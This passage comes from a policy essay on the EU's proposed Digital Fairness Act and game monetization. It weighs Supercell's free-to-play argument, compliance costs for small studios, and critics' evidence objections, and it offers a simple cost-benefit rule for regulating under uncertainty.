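Ilkka Paananen of Supercell argues that the Act would hurt the consumers it is meant to protect. About 95% of Supercell's monthly players pay nothing, and Paananen says that making it harder for the rest to pay would mean "fewer free games for everyone", Mobilegamer.biz reports. Free games are a real benefit, particularly for people who could not afford a $60 game. The monthly figure probably understates how many players ever pay, since someone who pays in March but not in April counts as non-paying in April.

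The strength of the argument depends on who is paying. Everyone involved benefits if wealthy collectors subsidize the game for other players, but if much of the money comes from people who cannot stop spending, the free players are benefiting from their losses. Supercell could help settle this by letting researchers question a sample of its heaviest spenders. Supercell and King have a direct interest in the dispute, because the EU's network of consumer authorities named both in September 2026 in coordinated action over how they sell virtual currency.

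The burden on small studios is easier to verify. The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists costs that do not shrink with a company's size, including a legal representative inside the EU, legal reviews, interface audits and a human to answer customers. Studios that avoid aggressive monetization would face them too. If these costs came to €20,000 a year, they would take 10% of revenue from a studio that earns €200,000 but 0.002% from a publisher that earns €1 billion. New rules could strengthen the large companies with the most advanced systems.

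The Scottish Games Network nevertheless accepts that a few aggressive companies provoked the legislation, and that the industry has no clear way to separate them from the rest. Rules that apply only to personalized offers or very high spending would target those companies better than rules for every game with a shop.

Critics also say that the evidence is too weak. Patrick Grady (2026) of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". He says that no clinical evidence shows the listed features cause addiction, and that a law against "excessive" use could just as well apply to books and television. His objection to the word "addictive" is fair, since a streak can keep people playing without making anyone ill. But people can overspend or lose sleep without having a disorder, and consumer law has never required a diagnosis to protect buyers from pressure.

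### Acting before the evidence is settled

Regulators rarely have proof of cause and effect when they act, so they have to compare the cost of acting wrongly with the cost of waiting. Let *q* be the probability that a practice causes the harm, *H* the harm a rule would prevent if it does, and *C* the rule's cost to everyone. The rule is worth adopting if

*q* × *H* > *C*, or *q* > *C* / *H*

A rule that costs €1 million a year and might prevent €10 million of harm is justified if the causal claim is more than 10% likely to be true. If it costs €8 million, the claim has to be more than 80% likely.

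Nobody has reliable figures for *H* and *C* in games, but the formula still helps to rank the rules. A ban on false countdowns places no burden on honest sellers, so weak evidence is enough. A default cap places little burden on adults because they can raise it. A ban on selling loot boxes to 17-year-olds is a greater burden, so it needs stronger evidence. The ban on fixed-price pay-to-win items for minors has the weakest support, since its burden is about as great and there is less evidence of harm.

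Waiting also leaves publishers with little reason to share the records that could settle the question, since uncertainty protects them from regulation. A duty to test would produce evidence while the debate continued, so critics who consider the evidence inadequate have good reason to support at least that rule.

Introducing rules everywhere at once could also make their effects harder to measure. Petrov relays a warning that publishers may not keep separate European versions of their games. If they make the same changes worldwide, researchers won't be able to compare Europe with countries where the games stayed the same. The EU could still give researchers a comparison by phasing in its less urgent rules, applying them to some randomly chosen games a year before the rest.
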